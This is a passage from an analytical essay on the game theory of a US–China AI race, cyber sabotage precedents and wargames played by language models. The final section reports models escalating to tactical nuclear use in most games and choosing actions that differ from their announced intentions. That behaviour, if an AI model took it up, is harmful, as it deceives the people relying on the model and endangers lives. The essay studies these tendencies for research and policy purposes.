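Repeated play usually encourages restraint, because a country that attacks today can expect retaliation tomorrow. If an attack leads to mutual sabotage in every later round, the original payoffs allow lasting restraint as long as each country values the next round at least 33% as much as the present one. With the wonder weapon, the threshold rises to 78%. If the first successful attack settled the race for good, there would be no later round in which to retaliate. An effect like this could explain why repetition makes Root's model less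 stable.

Countries may strike pre-emptively even when neither wants to win by force. Suppose again that the fear of retaliation lowers the payoff from attacking alone to 2. If the victim of a surprise attack gets 0, a country should hold back when it is at least 50% sure that its rival will too. If the damage lowers the victim's payoff to −10, the country has to be at least 92% sure, because waiting is now riskier even though the gain from attacking hasn't changed.

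In Root's last version, shared risks such as the misuse of AI could make cooperation possible. Much depends on how a country's own choice affects the risk. In the table below, a country that rejects cooperation both attacks its rival and keeps racing, and the numbers are again invented. They are the payoffs to one country when the shared risk costs it either 2 points in total or 2 points for each country that races:

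| | Both hold back | It attacks alone | Only its rival attacks | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No shared risk** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **One racing country creates all the risk** | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| **Each racing country adds to the risk** | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |

Root describes the shared risks as cumulative, meaning that each racing country adds to them. This is the more hopeful assumption, because holding back is then better whether or not a country trusts its rival, since joining the race would make a disaster more likely. If one racing country were enough to create all the risk, each country would hold back when it trusted its rival and attack when it did not.

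*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result by assuming that a country cannot reduce the danger by waiting. The paper begins with a nuclear first strike that succeeds with probability π, costs I to carry out and brings damage D if it fails. The strike is worth attempting only if the prize for success is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. More destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive because they increase D. With an 80% chance of success and a cost of 10, the prize has to be worth more than 37.5 if failure does 100 points of damage and 262.5 if it does 1,000.

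In the paper's AI race, a disaster hurts a country equally whether it waited or went ahead, so the damage cancels out when the country compares the two choices. If a country that waits gets nothing when its rival succeeds, going ahead is worthwhile for any prize above I/π, which is 12.5 with the same numbers, however bad the disaster would be. But this follows only if the rival will race regardless and the winner takes everything. Fearon disputes that the winner takes everything, at least for nuclear powers, and MAIM is an attempt to keep rivals from racing regardless.

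Other writers assume different payoffs and reach a more hopeful conclusion. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous for both countries that each should prefer mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma, because a country will hold back only if it believes that its rival will. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares mutual assured destruction to a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each hunts the stag only if sure that the other will too. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

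If the game is a stag hunt, inspections could be enough to prevent sabotage, because each country wants to hold back once it is sure the other will too. An agreement also needs penalties if the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a country then gains by attacking even when it is sure its rival won't. No model can establish which game American and Chinese leaders think they are playing.

### What cyberattacks and air strikes have led to

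In *AI 2027*, the United States responds to a Chinese theft with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan, but neither opens fire. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a conflict to escalate in steps that both sides understand, until one of them gives in. Mazarr doubts that either government would know when its rival had become dangerous enough to attack, so even a government that understood the steps would not know when to take the first one.

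The history of cyber conflict mostly supports the expectation in *AI 2027*. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers how AI might affect 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis collected. One proposition is that cyber conflict escalates within cyberspace but has not yet escalated out of it. Many scholars also consider the effects of past attacks small and reversible. Some compare cyberattacks to a "pressure release valve" because they let a government respond to a hostile act without sending its armed forces.

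A president who ordered cyberattacks on DeepCent in February 2027 could therefore reasonably expect China not to respond with force, especially as the attacks do no serious damage. The same history is much weaker evidence about how a government would respond to an attack that crippled its national AI project. Past cyberattacks may not have led to war partly because governments have avoided the kinds most likely to cause one. Another of the 48 propositions is that cyber conflict may invite escalation, miscalculation and instability.

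American officials might treat deaths as the threshold for war, since participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise considered a cyberattack that killed 26 people an act of war if China was responsible. Sabotage of an AI project might kill nobody, which would make it easier for a president to respond without force. But the president might consider losing the AI race worse than losing 26 lives, and the exercise didn't test how officials would compare the two.

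The risk of war could be considerable even if many past attacks had not led to one. If 100 comparable attacks had led to no wars, the true risk could still plausibly be as high as 3% per attack. At that rate, a government that needed 20 more attacks to get the delay it wanted would face about a 46% chance of war.

The attacker may also be the one that escalates. Neither Stuxnet nor the explosion at Natanz in 2021 led to a war at the time, but Iran kept enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel carried out 12 days of airstrikes on Iran. Much else had changed in the Middle East by then, so the earlier sabotage did not necessarily make the airstrikes more likely, and may even have postponed them. But a government whose covert attacks gain too little time may be tempted to use a stronger weapon. A government in an AI race would face the same temptation if its hackers could slow a rival by only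 a few per cent.

Iran's bombing of Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 is the closest physical precedent. But the United States and Israel had already gone to war with Iran on 28 February, so the fighting that followed is no guide to whether Washington would go to war over such an attack in peacetime. The bombing shows that a government at war may target an American company's data centres, even in other countries. This supports Mueller's point that AI sites could come under attack in a war that was not about AI.

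A conflict between the United States and China would be different because both have nuclear weapons and either might believe that its survival depended on the race. Nuclear weapons give leaders a very strong reason to avoid fighting, but the belief that a rival will soon dominate them gives them a reason to take risks they would normally reject. Past cyberattacks have rarely involved such high stakes, and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so neither precedent shows which pressure would be stronger.

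### Wargames between language models

AI models can play through many crises between nuclear powers quickly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of rival superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

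Threats led to further escalation more often than they made an opponent comply. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence at times. Models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, but attacks with strategic nuclear weapons were rare.

In Payne's games, conflict accelerated when both sides had a reputation for doing what they said. This counts against MAIM, which relies on believable threats to produce restraint. But the rules encouraged models to keep fighting, because every game had a winner. If neither side had eliminated the other, the side that was ahead at the end won. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to accept a draw, which these games did not allow.

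Deadlines had a large effect on how the models played. Payne set a time limit in 12 games and left nine open-ended. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude's share of wins fell from 100% to 33%. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to run out of time and lose. The games were about matters such as alliances, resources and regime survival, but the result is relevant to an AI race because a government that expected its rival to have superintelligence next month would also face a deadline.

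League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got very different results when they changed a model's instructions. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons lab. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

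In these games, an explicit goal apparently mattered more than extra weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation in earlier studies may have come from the games' design rather than a general tendency of the models. But they ran each version only a few times. Their players also described their moves freely, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so either difference could explain why their first two versions stayed peaceful.

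There is also evidence that models tend to be aggressive. Payne recounts a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but their behavior also depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. Models could have both a tendency to escalate and a strong response to instructions, and the experiments so far cannot separate the two.

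A model can make the same mistake every time, so running the same game a thousand times would not remove the problem. In Napoleonic wargames run by League and Dawson, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to its situation. In a simulated nuclear crisis, a model might similarly repeat what strategists wrote during the Cold War.

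League and Dawson propose a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing only whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a menu. Researchers could use the same design for a crisis over AI, telling the model playing China in some games to keep the country secure and in others to stop the United States from building superintelligence first. If the model attacked American data centres only under the second instruction, researchers would have little reason to treat the attacks as a prediction about China. But a government that asked an AI model for advice in a real crisis would have good reason to describe its goal carefully.
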